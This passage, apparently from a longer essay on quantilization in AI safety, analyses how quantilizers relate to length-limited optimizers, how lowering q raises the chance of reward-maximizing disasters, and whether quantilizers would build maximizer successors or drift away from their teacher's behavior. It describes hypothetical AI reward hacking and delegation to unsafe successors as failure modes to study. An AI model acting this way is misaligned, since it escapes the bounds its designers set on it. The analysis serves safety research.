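In a 2021 LessWrong post, itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer is practically the same as an optimizer that must describe its plan in at most about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or 6.6 bits for $q = 0.01$. The writer regards quantilizing as a failure too, because MIRI researchers had already considered controlling AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied.

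Suppose $D$ favors short plans, so that every $n$-bit plan has probability at least $2^{-(n+c)}$ for some constant $c$. A quantilizer with $q = 2^{-(n+c)}$ then scores at least as well as the best $n$-bit plan, because every plan in its top fraction is at least that good.

Conversely, in a long list of random samples from $D$, a sample in the top fraction $q$ will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of $1/q$ entries. Giving its position takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. An optimizer with that many bits, plus a constant number to describe the list, can do at least as well as that sample.

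Both halves compare only stated rewards, so they don't show how large the hidden loss is. If the list is a fresh random sample, the limited optimizer is the same as best-of-$n$ with $n = 1/q$, and its hidden loss is at most $k/q$, the same bound as for the quantilizer.

The guarantee disappears if the bits are measured relative to something other than $D$. "Write a program that maximizes the score" is a short instruction, so a limit on length may well permit it. If the teacher writes such a program once in a billion runs, doing so can carry a hidden loss of a billion $k$. The length-limited optimizer may do it every time, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does it at most once in ten million runs.

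The constant also matters, because ten extra bits may be a small correction to a description length but they multiply the permitted density ratio by 1,024. With $k = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, they would raise the limit on the expected hidden loss from 5 to 5,120.

So the equivalence is a fair criticism of quantilizers whose $D$ is a broad distribution over simple plans, a choice of $D$ that MIRI also warned about. When $D$ describes what careful people do, the protection comes from $D$, and counting bits doesn't measure that protection.

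### The temptation to lower q

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that quantilizing gives the designer a parameter to adjust. Each adjustment seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

Suppose that one in a thousand of the teacher's runs ends in a disaster that gets the highest stated reward. With $q = 0.1$, the agent causes the disaster in 1 percent of runs, so twenty trial runs have an 82 percent chance of avoiding it. Suppose they do, and the designer therefore lowers $q$ to 0.01. The stated reward rises again, but the agent now causes the disaster in 10 percent of runs, and another twenty trials have only a 12 percent chance of avoiding it. At $q = 0.001$, the agent causes the disaster in every run.

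In the robust reward problem, the designer can't choose $q$ freely, because $k$ determines the best $q$. Demski's essay lists a similar property as an advantage of quantilizing: greater certainty about the reward justifies more optimization. But somebody still has to choose $k$, and no sample of demonstrations can prove that it is small enough without further assumptions. A company that wants more from its agent could simply choose a more optimistic $k$. The mathematics doesn't prevent this, but requiring someone other than the agent's developer to set $k$ might help.

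### Successors

Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that quantilizing would "tile", meaning that a quantilizer would pass its way of choosing on to the agents it builds. It has no special reason to build another quantilizer, or to remain one when it improves itself.

MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely delegate to a maximizer if plans to do so are rare enough in $D$. But suppose that one human plan in a thousand involves building a successor, half of these successors are maximizers and half are quantilizers, and the plans with maximizers have the highest stated rewards. A 0.01-quantilizer then builds a maximizer 5 percent of the time, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.0005$ always does. The ranking does not favor the safer successor, because the stated reward omits whatever makes the maximizer dangerous.

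An agent with Appel's kind of goal would have a reason to prefer the safer one. Gillen observes that if the agent randomizes because it plans for the worst case, it will want its successors to randomize for the same reason. This argument again assumes that the limit on the hidden loss is correct and covers what successors do. Existing formal results on agents that trust their successors apply only to limited kinds of decision-making, such as satisficing.

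Even a series of quantilizers, each building the next, can drift away from the teacher's behavior. If a 0.1-quantilizer builds a successor that samples from the top tenth of the first agent's behavior, the successor may take some actions a hundred times as often as the teacher did. After ten generations the factor can be ten billion, as it was for the trading program's ten loans. To prevent this, each successor would have to use the original $D$ and $q$.
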